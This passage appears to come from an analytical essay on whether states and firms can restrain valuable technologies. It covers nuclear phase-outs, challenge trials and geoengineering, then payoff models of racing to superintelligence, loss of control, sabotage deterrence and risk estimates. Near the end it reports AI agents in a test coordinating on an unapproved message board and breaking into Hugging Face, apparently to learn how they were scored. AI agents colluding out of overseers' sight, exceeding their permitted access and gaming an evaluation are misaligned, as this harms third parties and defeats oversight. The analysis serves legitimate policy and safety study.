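Germany is the best-documented case. Angela Merkel's government decided in 2010 to keep the country's reactors running longer, so it evidently thought they were worth having. It reversed that decision in 2011, after the meltdowns at Fukushima in Japan. Heninger cites a study by the economists Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, which estimates that closing the first half of the reactors added $1.6 billion a year in operating costs and $1.8 billion in climate damage, while saving $0.2 billion by avoiding nuclear waste and the risk of accidents.

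The net loss of $3.2 billion was less than 0.1% of German national income. But the study found that dirtier air caused 1,100 more deaths a year. At $10 million per death, close to the values American regulators use, those deaths would add $11 billion. By far the largest cost therefore fell on people who could not have known that the closures had made them ill.

Italians voted against nuclear power in 1987, the year after the Chernobyl disaster, and the country had shut its four plants by 1990. A later government said the decision had cost more than €50 billion, though it wanted to build new reactors and so had reason to choose a large figure. In 2011, 94% of voters rejected its plan.

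France embraced nuclear power after the 1973 oil crisis, partly because it had so little oil of its own. Italy also imported most of its fuel, but it rejected nuclear power. France's choice seems to support the view that countries give up a technology only when they have a substitute, while Italy's counts against it. However, Italy bought electricity from France, much of it from reactors, so it kept some of the benefit of the technology it had rejected at home.

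### Challenge trials for vaccines

In the last stage of an ordinary vaccine trial, researchers give thousands of people either the vaccine or a placebo, then wait to see who catches the disease. In a human challenge trial, they deliberately infect a much smaller group of volunteers and can get an answer in about two months. Scientists have used the method for dozens of diseases, including malaria, influenza and cholera. More than 38,000 people offered to take part in challenge trials for COVID-19, but the first took place only after regulators had approved several vaccines.

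Heninger's AI Impacts study of challenge trials (2023) starts from an estimate that the pandemic cost the United States $10 trillion to $22 trillion over 25 months, or $0.4 trillion to $0.9 trillion a month. Ending it two months sooner would therefore have saved the country $0.8 trillion to $1.8 trillion. The United States has about a quarter of the world economy, so the worldwide saving would be four times as large, roughly $3 trillion to $7 trillion. Heninger also considers exposing volunteers directly to sick people from March 2020, which might have saved six months. By the same method, that would be worth $10 trillion to $21 trillion, mostly above the published range, but he calls the idea very speculative.

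The two-month saving depends on researchers having grown the virus to medical standards, found a safe dose and prepared isolation units by July 2020. Heninger reports that this preparation usually takes at least 12 to 18 months but could take as little as eight. Scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020, so eight months of preparation and a two-month challenge trial would have ended around November, when Pfizer published the results of its ordinary trial. The challenge trial would then have saved no time. To save two months, researchers would have had to prepare faster than Heninger's shortest estimate or do much of the work before the pandemic.

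The calculation also assumes that earlier vaccines would have prevented two full months of average losses. But American deaths fell by only about a fifth, from 540,000 in the first year of the pandemic to 430,000 in the second. If other costs fell by the same proportion, having vaccines two months earlier would have saved the world roughly $0.7 trillion to $1.4 trillion. Heninger thinks this comparison understates the effect of vaccines, since new variants appeared and people took fewer precautions. A benefit of about $1 trillion is therefore plausible if challenge trials could have brought vaccines forward by two months, but it is much less certain that they could have.

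Heninger estimates that Pfizer or Moderna could have made billions of dollars in extra profit by finishing its vaccine two months earlier, perhaps only a thousandth of the benefit to the world. Even that may be too high, because demand for vaccines was not changing quickly, so a company would still have sold its doses later.

### Norms, blame, accidents and lost experience

Informal disapproval seems to have been powerful in all three cases. AI Impacts suggests that if Pfizer had defied regulators and medical ethics by infecting volunteers, it might have lost its standing among doctors and perhaps gone out of business. An oil executive who paid to dim the sun would sound like "a Bond movie villain".

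Norms of this kind are strongest when a field is small, because a few respected scientists influence what others study and what governments fund. The same scientists can also undo such norms. In 2006 the Nobel-winning atmospheric chemist Paul Crutzen published a paper that took geoengineering seriously, and by 2009 researchers were publishing more than 50 papers a year on the subject.

Congress created the US system of research ethics boards in 1974, after scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which government doctors left Black men with syphilis untreated. People will blame a board if a volunteer dies in a trial it approved, but almost nobody will blame it if thousands die because it delayed a vaccine, since nobody can tell which of them an earlier vaccine would have saved. Researchers can't appeal a board's decision, and the board gets little credit when a trial succeeds. Boards therefore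 have a strong incentive to be cautious, regardless of a trial's value.

However, Heninger gives no example of a board that refused a challenge trial of a COVID-19 vaccine, so the companies may never have asked to run one. Some of the caution was also reasonable. Rosenheck (2022), in *Risk, benefit, and social value in Covid-19 human challenge studies*, accepts that the benefits could have been immense but notes that the risks of infecting healthy people with a new and deadly virus were not low.

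Accidents can change public opinion far more than their death tolls would suggest. The Japanese government has attributed one death at Fukushima to radiation, and estimates of the eventual cancer cases range from none to a few hundred. The worst dam failure in history killed about 200,000 people, yet dams are not nearly as notorious as nuclear power. AI Impacts can't tell how much such disasters cause opposition and how much they give existing opponents a good example. The German case suggests that they do both. Germany's anti-nuclear movement was decades old by 2011, but Merkel's government changed its mind only after Fukushima.

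Restraint can also make a technology less valuable by preventing people from learning how to build it cheaply. Costs often fall by a constant fraction each time total production doubles. At 20% per doubling, five doublings would cut the cost by about two-thirds. Nuclear power followed this pattern at first, but around 1970 costs began to rise in most countries. American reactors started in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to finish as those from the 1960s and cost nine times as much, partly because regulators changed the rules during construction. Utilities then ordered fewer plants, so builders gained less experience. Orders also fell because growth in electricity demand slowed after the 1973 oil crisis.

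That makes it hard to judge what a restrained technology would have been worth. Nuclear power now looks too expensive in the United States, but it might be much cheaper if the country had kept building reactors. Maas warned that people tend to assume an abandoned technology could never have worked, and they can also wrongly assume that it would always have been expensive.

### What the cases show about large economic gains

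Technologies are sometimes held back despite large economic gains. But AI Impacts says the biggest reason to doubt its own cases is uncertainty about who would have captured those gains, and this affects the trillion-dollar cases most. Nobody who could have started geoengineering or run a challenge trial stood to receive a trillion dollars for doing so.

Germany is better evidence, although the sums are far smaller. Its government closed working reactors that it had recently decided to keep, and it governed nearly everyone who would pay for the closures. Italy has gone without nuclear power for 36 years, much longer than it takes to build a reactor, so a defender of the Mechanize thesis can't easily argue that Italy just hasn't built one yet.

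These cases do not refute Barnett and colleagues' narrower claim about quick and overwhelming advantages, however. Germany could use coal and gas instead, and vaccine companies could run ordinary trials. Closing its reactors made Germany slightly poorer but did not let France dictate to it, whereas a country without nuclear weapons may have to fear one that has them.

Most of the restraint was also limited to individual countries. That matters less for nuclear power than for AI, because the danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of reactors. Italians made themselves somewhat safer by closing theirs, even though France kept building. AI Impacts points out that a single powerful AI system might endanger the whole world, in which case stopping most projects would not be enough.

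Geoengineering is the closest parallel, since one large country could change the climate for everyone and none has yet tried. But opponents discouraged research on it before many people had built careers or companies around it, and it is too late for that with AI. Rivalry may also begin to matter more, since *Planetary Power* (Lazard, 2026) finds that governments and companies increasingly seem to pursue geoengineering for a strategic edge.

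### Whether the restraint is lasting

The norm against geoengineering research has weakened as hopes of limiting warming to 1.5 degrees have faded. Hundreds of researchers once signed an agreement calling for an end to public funding of this research. In October 2026, more than 250 people attended a three-day summit on climate intervention in Reykjavik, according to Heatmap News' *Geoengineering's Closed-Door Coming-Out Party in Iceland* (2026). The Heinrich Böll Foundation's *Who funds and who pays* (2026), which opposes the technology, finds that funding rose sharply between 2020 and 2025.

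Some of the new money is private. Stardust, a start-up developing reflective particles, has raised $75 million and wants governments as customers (Young 2026, *Stardust has raised $75m to develop sunlight-reflecting particles*). Its scientists have begun publishing research, including *Uptake of stratospheric species on minerals proposed for stratospheric aerosol injection* (2026). The money would pay for less than a tenth of one year's deployment at even the lowest cost estimate, so Stardust can't cool the planet alone, but it has a direct financial interest in persuading a government to try. Luke Iseman, a less patient entrepreneur whose company releases balloons of sulphur dioxide, told Noema in *Inside Silicon Valley’s Grand Ambitions To Control Our Planet’s Thermostat* that "we shouldn't have to ask permission".

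Tennessee, Louisiana and Florida have banned geoengineering. In the latest session, legislators in 29 American states introduced 70 bills against it or other weather modification. Only one passed, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Conspiracy Theories Should Not Dictate Research*, which attributes many of the bills to the false belief that aircraft already spray the public with chemicals. *Why do actors oppose the development and use of solar Geoengineering technologies* identifies eight objections that are more serious, including the risk of delaying cuts in emissions, and finds that a norm against using the technology is gradually spreading. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) reports an argument that international law also weighs against its use. More people are working on geoengineering, but opposition to its use is also becoming more organised.

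Nuclear power has recovered further, partly because of AI. ABC News' *US reviving shuttered nuclear plants to meet growing demand, power data centers* (2026) reports that the US government is lending up to $4.4 billion to restart three closed plants, in Michigan, Pennsylvania and Iowa. Their owners had shut them largely because their electricity cost too much. Technology companies will now pay a premium for power from two of them to supply data centres, and Tom's Hardware's *US restarts three shut-down nuclear reactors to feed AI data centers* names Microsoft and Google as backers. The three plants would provide less than 0.5% of American electricity. Apparently no commercial reactor has ever restarted after its owner began decommissioning it.

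Changes to the safety rules could matter more, because they would affect every new reactor. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to decide on licences within 18 months and to reconsider its assumption that even the smallest dose of radiation adds some risk. Guerra and Khlaaf's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) argues that the government is undermining nuclear regulation for the sake of AI. AI Now Institute's *Reject AI as Justification to Roll Back Nuclear Energy Regulations* points out that new reactors often take ten to twenty years to develop. Looser rules may therefore do little for the data centres that are supposed to justify them. Public opposition could also return. Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that communities near the plants may resist if they carry the risks and get few of the benefits.

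Other countries have moved in both directions. In May 2025 Belgium's parliament repealed its law to phase out nuclear power, and two days later Taiwan shut its last working reactor.

But people don't always stop holding a technology back when it becomes more valuable. Germany's remaining reactors became far more valuable after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 and cut off much of the country's gas, but the government kept them open for only a few extra months. Challenge trials were never worth more than in 2020, yet researchers didn't use one to test a COVID-19 vaccine before the first approvals. American nuclear power may have been easier to revive because much of what held it back was high costs, which a customer willing to pay more could cover. To keep the German reactors open longer, ministers would have had to reverse a decision they had defended to voters for more than a decade.

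## Whether the risk of catastrophe offsets the prize

A government that gave up superintelligence while a rival kept working on it might lose its independence. Germany had no such fear of France when it closed its nuclear reactors. But a government that built superintelligence might lose control of it and destroy its own country, a danger that Truman did not have to weigh when he ordered work on the hydrogen bomb. Whether the risk of catastrophe outweighs the risk of falling behind depends on how much a state would gain by winning and on how likely and how severe a catastrophe would be.

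### When restraint is worth more than winning

Suppose two states could each build superintelligence, and one of them is sure that the other will hold back. It can hold back too, or it can race alone and win unless something goes wrong. Its choice depends on four quantities:

- W, the value of winning
- R, the value of mutual restraint
- −L, the value of a catastrophe such as loss of control
- p, the probability that racing ends in catastrophe

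Zero on this scale is the value of living under the rival's domination, so L = 0 means the state considers a catastrophe exactly as bad as defeat.

Racing alone is worth (1 − p)W − pL on average, which equals W − p(W + L). Restraint is therefore better when

p > (W − R) / (W + L)

If W is 100, R is 60 and L is 0, the threshold is 40/100, or 40%. If L is 300 instead, the threshold falls to 40/400, or 10%. The table keeps R at 60 and varies W and L.

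| Value of winning (W) | L = 0 | L = 300 | L = 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 10% | 1.3% |
| 200 | 70% | 28% | 4.4% |
| 1,000 | 94% | 72% | 24% |

A bigger prize raises the threshold, so the value of superintelligence does make restraint harder. For any risk short of certainty, some prize is large enough to justify racing. If the risk is 50% and L is 300, for example, winning has to be worth more than 420. The claim that superintelligence is too valuable to forgo therefore holds only if W is very large and L does not grow with it.

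The value of restraint also depends on whether the states forgo superintelligence or only pause. Suppose they pause until they can build it together with only a 2% risk of catastrophe, and each state's share of success is worth 80 after allowing for the wait. The pause is then worth 72.4 (0.98 × 80 − 0.02 × 300), and with W at 100 the threshold drops from 10% to about 7%. At a risk of 8% or 9%, a state should accept the pause but refuse to forgo superintelligence.

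### If the rival races too

We also assume that a state that holds back while its rival races ends up either dominated or caught in the rival's catastrophe. We assume too that if both race, each has an even chance of winning and the second racer adds nothing to the risk. With W at 100, R at 60 and L at 300, one state's average payoffs are as follows.

| This state | Its rival | Payoff if p is 5% | Payoff if p is 15% |
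|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | Holds back | 60 | 60 |
| Races | Holds back | 80 | 40 |
| Races | Races | 32.5 | −2.5 |
| Holds back | Races | −15 | −45 |

At a 5% risk of catastrophe, the states face a prisoner's dilemma, in which each does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer mutual restraint to a mutual race. At 15%, they face a trust dilemma, in which each should hold back if it expects its rival to hold back, and race only if it expects its rival to race. The threshold between the two is 10%.

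These results depend on the assumptions. If the second racer raised the risk from 5% to 20%, perhaps because both sides cut corners, a mutual race would be worth −20 to each state, and a state sure that its rival would race should hold back and accept −15. Each side would then try to convince the other that it was certain to race, as in the game of chicken. If winning were worth 200, both states would prefer an even race to mutual restraint at any risk below 10%, so neither would want a treaty.

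Restraint can fail even in a trust dilemma. At a 15% risk, a state that holds back gains 20 if its rival does the same but loses 42.5 if its rival races, so it should hold back only if it is at least 68% sure that its rival will too. At a 30% risk, it needs to be only about 30% sure. States can therefore accept less reliable verification when the technology is more dangerous.

### Why a more powerful technology may be more dangerous to its owner

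In the formula, the prize and the danger are separate numbers, but Katzke and Futerman argue that the two rise together. They start from the racers' belief that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive advantage over every other military, and consider what else would be true if the racers were right.

A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent would have a strong reason to attack the leading project before it finished. It might bet that a cyberattack or a conventional strike on data centres and chip factories would not bring nuclear retaliation. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways the United States might avoid such an attack. Its rivals might not have noticed what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The project might stay secret, but its size makes that unlikely. Or the rivals might think they could win, but they would believe that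 only if the race were so close that nobody had time to spare for safety. Espionage would not solve the problem either, because a rival that could steal the technology would erase the American lead, and one that couldn't would have more reason to attack.

Loss of control would also be at its worst, because a system that could defeat every foreign army could probably defeat its owner's as well. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate how likely loss of control is, but they argue that a decisive lead makes it more likely. One state could get so far ahead only if its AI improved extremely quickly, and methods for controlling one system might then fail on its successor before anyone had found new ones.

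Even a superintelligence that obeyed its owners could damage the country that built it. If the United States raced to build one to protect democracy from China, it could lose its own democracy, because the official, agency or company in charge of the system would have the same advantage over fellow citizens as over foreigners. That would make a coup much easier.

This argument is a good reply to people who expect a decisive advantage, but it doesn't apply to a government that expects only an ordinary military lead and a much richer economy. The argument about war also seems weaker than the one about loss of control. The United States never attacked the Soviet Union to protect its monopoly on the atomic bomb, and China or Russia would have to attack a country that could already destroy them.

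Katzke and Futerman concede that a rational state could still race to build superintelligence. In their example, the United States believes that building it carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build it. If American leaders consider Chinese domination as bad as extinction, they should go ahead.

That conclusion changes if they think extinction is much worse than domination. Suppose a Chinese system would also have a 10% chance of escaping control. Holding back would then mean a 2% chance of extinction and an 18% chance of domination, compared with a 10% chance of extinction from going ahead. The United States should hold back if extinction is more than 2.25 times as bad as domination. The physicist Arthur Compton took an extreme view when he discussed the possibility that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere. He said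 it was better to accept slavery under the Nazis than to take any chance of ending humanity.

### Leaders who gain when their citizens lose

Katzke and Futerman treat each state as a single actor that wants above all to survive. But a leader might want other things, and could be attracted to concentrated power that endangers citizens if he or she expects to hold it.

Suppose catastrophe is worth −300 to everyone and mutual restraint is worth 60. Winning is worth 150 to a country's leader but only 80 to its citizens, because they would lose some of their freedom. Restraint is then better for the citizens if the risk of catastrophe is above about 5%, but better for the leader only if the risk is above 20%. At a 10% risk, the leader should race even though the citizens should want restraint. Companies could have a similar effect on policy if they kept the profits of success while most of the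 harm from failure fell on everyone else.

Other people deny that the danger is real. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025), a philosophical analysis, cites articles that call warnings of doom a distraction from the harm AI already does. A leader who agrees with them will set p close to zero and see a prisoner's dilemma, or no dilemma. Katzke and Futerman's argument would not persuade that leader, because even an enormous loss counts for little if its probability is close enough to zero. Both objections help explain why a state might race when most of its people would be better off if it didn't, but neither shows that racing is wise.

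### Which dilemma it is

According to RAND, one of its studies found that the United States and China could face a prisoner's dilemma over artificial general intelligence. Katzke and Futerman describe a trust dilemma, in which mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state, racing alone 2, a mutual race 1, and holding back alone 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it sees even an 11% chance that its rival will do the same. But holding back alone, and so losing the race, is only one point worse than a mutual race, which is hard to reconcile with the assumption that states consider domination the worst outcome. In the earlier example with a 15% risk, where losing is much worse, the state had to be 68% sure that its rival would hold back.

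In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with the payoffs that supporters of a race seem to have in mind, adjust them after each part of their argument, and arrive at a trust dilemma.

| Stage | Mutual restraint | Racing alone | Mutual race | Holding back alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case for racing | 3 | 4 | 2 | 0 |
| After counting the dangers of a race | 3 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
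| After doubting that the winner could dominate | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| After adding the benefits of cooperation | 5 | 3 | 1 | 0 |

They ask readers to pay attention to the order of the payoffs, not the exact numbers. In the second row, a mutual race becomes more dangerous, but each state is still tempted to race alone, so the situation is still a prisoner's dilemma. It becomes a trust dilemma only in the last row, once they have added benefits such as joint safety research. In the third row, they take one point off racing alone, partly because a state that raced ahead might lose control of its own AI. If they had taken off two, racing alone would have been worth less than restraint even without the added benefits of cooperation, and the situation would already have been a trust dilemma.

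Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also argue that making AI do what its developers intend would remove only one of five catastrophic risks, a takeover by misaligned AI. The others are deliberate misuse, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a gradual transfer of power to AI systems that each do as they are told. If each of the five had a 3% chance and they were independent, the total risk would be about 14%, above the 10% threshold. The risks may not be independent, though. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that evidence against a takeover by misaligned AI might make misuse more likely, because people could then direct powerful systems as they wished.

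Supporters of racing sometimes say that faster progress helps safety too, because researchers need advanced systems to study. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if AI develops twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems. Tests for dangerous abilities are also much less useful to a developer that can't risk stopping when a system fails them.

They take no position on what a state should do if its rival is certain to race. They think this certainty is unrealistic, partly because a state that starts racing makes its rival more likely to race. In 2025 they didn't think a race had begun, since governments were investing little in frontier AI and many leading models were free to download. The argument is weaker if officials already believe they are in a race, but a state can still influence how hard its rival races.

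The two dilemmas are also less distinct than the debate over them suggests. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) models two countries that both gain from a mutual pause but are each tempted to advance in secret. Monitoring can remove that temptation if it costs no more than either country gains from the agreement, although a mutual race remains possible. So the same two countries could face something like a prisoner's dilemma without monitoring and a trust dilemma with it. Growing computing power also makes the pause harder to maintain, and in Gan's main example the agreement stops being worthwhile after about 19 months.

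### How rivalry erodes caution

In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman model teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses how much care to take. More care slows a team down, but the winner's level of care is the probability that its AI is safe.

Suppose a team values its own safe victory at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e measures how much the teams dislike the idea of each other winning. If two teams know each other's skill, the leader can afford a safety level of only

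head start / e

on a scale where full precautions would use up a head start of 1. If the leader took any more care, the second team would do better by cutting corners and overtaking it. With a head start of 0.2 and complete hostility (e = 1), the AI has only a 20% chance of being safe. If the teams are half as hostile, the chance rises to 40%. If neither minds the other winning, the leader can take every precaution.

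In this model, a larger gap between winning and losing makes teams less cautious, regardless of the technology's total value. An AI that made every country equally rich would be enormously valuable, but nobody would need to take risks to build it first. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that the danger can grow when there are more teams, and when the teams know more about one another's abilities. This complicates arms control, because inspections that revealed how close a race was without stopping it might make both sides more reckless.

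More recent models give similar results for companies. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that once a market passes a critical size, firms race even though they expect that reaching their goal will, on average, leave them worse off. They also find that dividing the same resources among more firms shifts effort from safety to speed.

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates how a common rule could affect three laboratories as they take AI from automating machine-learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this takes 18 months and the risk of catastrophe is 75%. If a rule limits how much computing power each can use for research, it takes 69 months and the risk is about 4%. The 75% is an assumption that Gan took from a published scenario. The comparison is more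 useful than either number, although it depends on safety research remaining productive throughout the extra four years. The benefit is much smaller when only one laboratory follows the rule.

Gan also describes a model by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which two firms race indefinitely if the risk is low but not if it is high. That agrees with the threshold formula. The firms also find it harder to slow down if they can hide their abilities.

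Standard investment theory predicts that people will delay a large and uncertain project because they can learn more by waiting. Tan's *The Suicide Region* tries to explain why the United States and China are instead speeding up investment in AI while acknowledging that it could cause a global catastrophe. The paper argues that they are racing to move first, since waiting is worth much less if a rival may act in the meantime.

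### Why extra income is worth less and less

Winning can justify almost any risk only if its value has no limit. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the economist Charles Jones examines whether that value is limited. He imagines an AI that makes consumption grow by 10% a year but has a 1% chance each year of killing everyone, and asks how long people should keep using it.

In this model, they should continue until a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the growth rate is ten times the annual risk. A year of an American's life is now worth about $250,000, and average consumption is about $40,000 a year, so the ratio is about six. The ratio rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose by dying and gain less from another dollar.

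If the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, how long people should run it depends on how quickly extra income loses its value. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, they should run it for 40 years, raising consumption 55-fold and accepting a one-in-three chance of extinction. If extra income loses its value somewhat faster, as many economists assume, they should stop after four and a half years, with consumption up 57% and a 4% chance of extinction. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not start at all under either assumption.

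Jones also considers a gamble in which people take the whole risk at once in return for permanently faster growth or immediate infinite consumption. The table gives the highest risk they should accept.

| How quickly extra income loses its value | 10% annual growth | Infinite consumption |
|---|---|---|
| Slowly (risk aversion of about 1) | 35% | 93% |
| Faster (risk aversion of 2) | 4.9% | 7.1% |
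| Faster still (risk aversion of 3) | 1.9% | 2.6% |

The surprisingly low figure of 7.1% follows from the threshold formula. When risk aversion is 2, a person's well-being in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption and today's level is 1. Well-being today is therefore 6, and even infinite consumption can't raise it above 7. Death counts as 0. Setting W at 7, R at 6 and L at 0 gives a threshold of one-seventh, or about 14%. But ordinary growth of 2% a year would eventually provide part of the same gain. Including that growth raises R to 6.5 and halves the threshold to 7.1%.

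Better health could change the answer, because extra years of life do not lose value the way extra goods do. If AI also halved the death rate, the acceptable risk in exchange for 10% growth would rise from 4.9% to 29%, or from 1.9% to 26.5% in the most cautious case. People who care a great deal about future generations might accept even more risk, since those generations would also live longer. The hope of curing diseases may therefore be a better argument for racing than the trillions of dollars that investors talk about.

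Jones asks what would be best for everyone, but companies and governments don't decide that way. Shareholders who own many companies may value the second trillion dollars nearly as much as the first, so the limit on well-being would not restrain the firms they own. A government may want superintelligence mostly for security, but security has a limit too, because a state that nobody can successfully attack gains little safety from becoming stronger. Only a government that wanted to dominate others would have much use for the extra power.

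Jones's model also leaves out the possibility of making AI safer first. Jones notes that it may be best to wait until people have reduced the risk as far as they can, then decide whether to take it. Like the threshold formula, this is a better argument for pausing than for forgoing superintelligence.

A later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), estimates what people should pay to avoid the danger. American policymakers value a life at about $10 million, so avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's national income per head. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year to reduce the risk from AI is worthwhile in most of the cases considered, even if one gives no weight to future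 generations.

Furman estimates that ending the AI boom would cost less than 1% of GDP in each of the first two years, so the immediate cost of a pause looks affordable if the pause makes AI safer.

### The threat of sabotage

A state might also hold back because its rivals would sabotage its project. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the entrepreneur Alexandr Wang argue that any great power would sabotage another's project as it approached superintelligence. The sabotage would start, perhaps, with covert tampering and go as far as physical attacks on data centres. They call this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

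Sabotage makes racing less attractive even when the technology is fairly safe. In the earlier example with a 5% risk of catastrophe, racing alone was worth 80 and mutual restraint 60. If successful sabotage leaves a state with only 20, racing is no better than mutual restraint once the chance of such sabotage reaches one in three. Rivals are more likely to attack when they fear the technology more, so a bigger prize also raises the risk of losing it to sabotage.

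*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) suggests that threats of sabotage may arise by default, and cites as precedents the Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's nuclear programme and later cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. These precedents are only moderately encouraging, because Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its arsenal anyway.

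In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that the threat would be believable. He argues that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither would know when to attack, because superintelligence would probably arrive in many small steps and sooner in some fields than in others. A state might also hurry to finish before its rival could strike. He points out that Cold War deterrence worked because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM depends on both sides being ready to do so. He would rather both countries promised not to attack each other's AI projects and made their own systems and societies harder to damage.

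Other critics focus on detection. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* identifies a key assumption of MAIM, that outsiders can detect some level of progress while there is still time to stop it. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that detection would be harder than MAIM's supporters admit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that attacks on large data centres would not stop improvements in chips and algorithms, so deterrence would probably delay superintelligence but not prevent it. If projects became very hard to hack, rivals could attack them only with missiles.

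Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that capable states would probably threaten sabotage even if no one recommended it, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into stable deterrence. The first claim seems stronger than the second. A government that believed it was about to lose its independence would at least consider sabotage. But it might strike by mistake, or too late, and a rival that expected an attack might move its work underground. The risk of sabotage is a reason not to race, but it is a poor substitute for an agreement.

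### How likely people think catastrophe is

Estimates of the risk differ so much that they can support either dilemma. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a paper on pacing AI, cites two of the best-known sources. In a 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or something similarly permanent and severe, was 5% or 10%, depending on how the question was worded. In 2022, Samotsvety, a group of successful forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at about 25%.

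In a forecasting tournament the same year, the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and about 0.4% among generalist forecasters with good records. Individual opinions range more widely. Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for work on neural networks, considers the danger smaller than that of an asteroid, while the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks that superintelligence built with anything like current methods would almost certainly kill everyone. In 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic put the chance of things going "really, really badly" at 25%.

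The 75% risk that Gan borrowed is probably the highest recent figure from an organised forecasting effort. It comes from a 2026 example by the AI Futures Project and applies to development at full speed. The group's figure falls to about 40% if outside assessors estimate each company's risk and the government caps it. Gan also reports results for a risk of 25%.

| Source | Outcome | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
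| Generalist forecasters, 2022 | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | About 0.4% |
| AI experts in the same tournament | Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 3% |
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or similarly severe disempowerment | 5% or 10% |
| Samotsvety, 2022 | Takeover by misaligned AI by 2100 | About 25% |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | Catastrophe during full-speed development | 75% |

Some of the disagreement arises because the estimates cover different outcomes. An AI could take power without killing everyone, and a forecast for the whole century includes the possibility that nobody builds superintelligence. The p in the formula is the risk if a state races, so it should usually be higher than an overall forecast. For example, if a race is 50% likely and all the danger comes from racing, an overall risk of 5% implies a 10% risk for a state that races. The estimates from 2022 and 2023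 also predate most of the progress that now worries people.

Nobody can settle the disagreement by counting past cases, because there are none. But a state doesn't need an exact figure. It only needs to know whether the risk is above the threshold at which mutual restraint becomes better than racing. With W at 100, R at 60 and L at 300, a leader who accepted the AI Futures Project's or Samotsvety's estimate should prefer mutual restraint, while one who accepted the generalist forecasters' estimate should race. The AI researchers' answers fall at or below the threshold, and a modest change in how bad the leader thought extinction would be could change the choice.

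No government seems to have published its own estimate of the risk. Even a high estimate might not make a leader back down. During the Cuban missile crisis, President Kennedy put the chance of nuclear war at between one in three and one in two, according to AI Frontiers. He had ordered the blockade of Cuba anyway, because he thought letting the Soviet missiles stay would be worse.

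## How firms and governments answered the 2026 calls to slow AI

Kennedy ordered the blockade of Cuba although he thought it might well end in nuclear war, so leaders' stated fears are a poor guide to their actions. In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the AI developer xAI, all spoke in favour of slowing AI down. Few people expected to gain more from superintelligence than these three. If fear can change the behaviour of people who expect to gain from it, their companies should have begun to give something up that autumn.

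### From the summer's incidents to a resignation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, described the attack in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages on a board OpenAI had not approved, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how OpenAI scored the test.

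American officials were already holding some models back. Fortune (2026) reported at the end of July that Anthropic had suspended two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials decided it had similar abilities. The government imposed these delays quickly, and they affected valuable products. But they limited who could use the models, and the companies could presumably keep using them for their own research.

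The same month, employees of the leading AI companies warned in a petition that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress". They did not ask for a slowdown, only for the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, lists Amodei and several other Anthropic co-founders among the signatories.

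On 8 September, Jacob Coxon announced that he had resigned from Anthropic after three years of training models there and at OpenAI. *What the Past Tumultuous Week in AI Safety is All About* (Mok, 2026) quotes him accusing both companies of "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". His post drew more than 170 million views. He also said that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives chose milder words for the press.

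If Coxon is right about his former colleagues, many people who feared catastrophe kept working towards it. They may have stayed because they thought leaving would change nothing, even if they didn't think the benefits were worth the danger. An executive who expects a rival to build the same system anyway can reason the same way. When Coxon left, Anthropic lost one researcher, whom it could replace.

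### What Amodei promised

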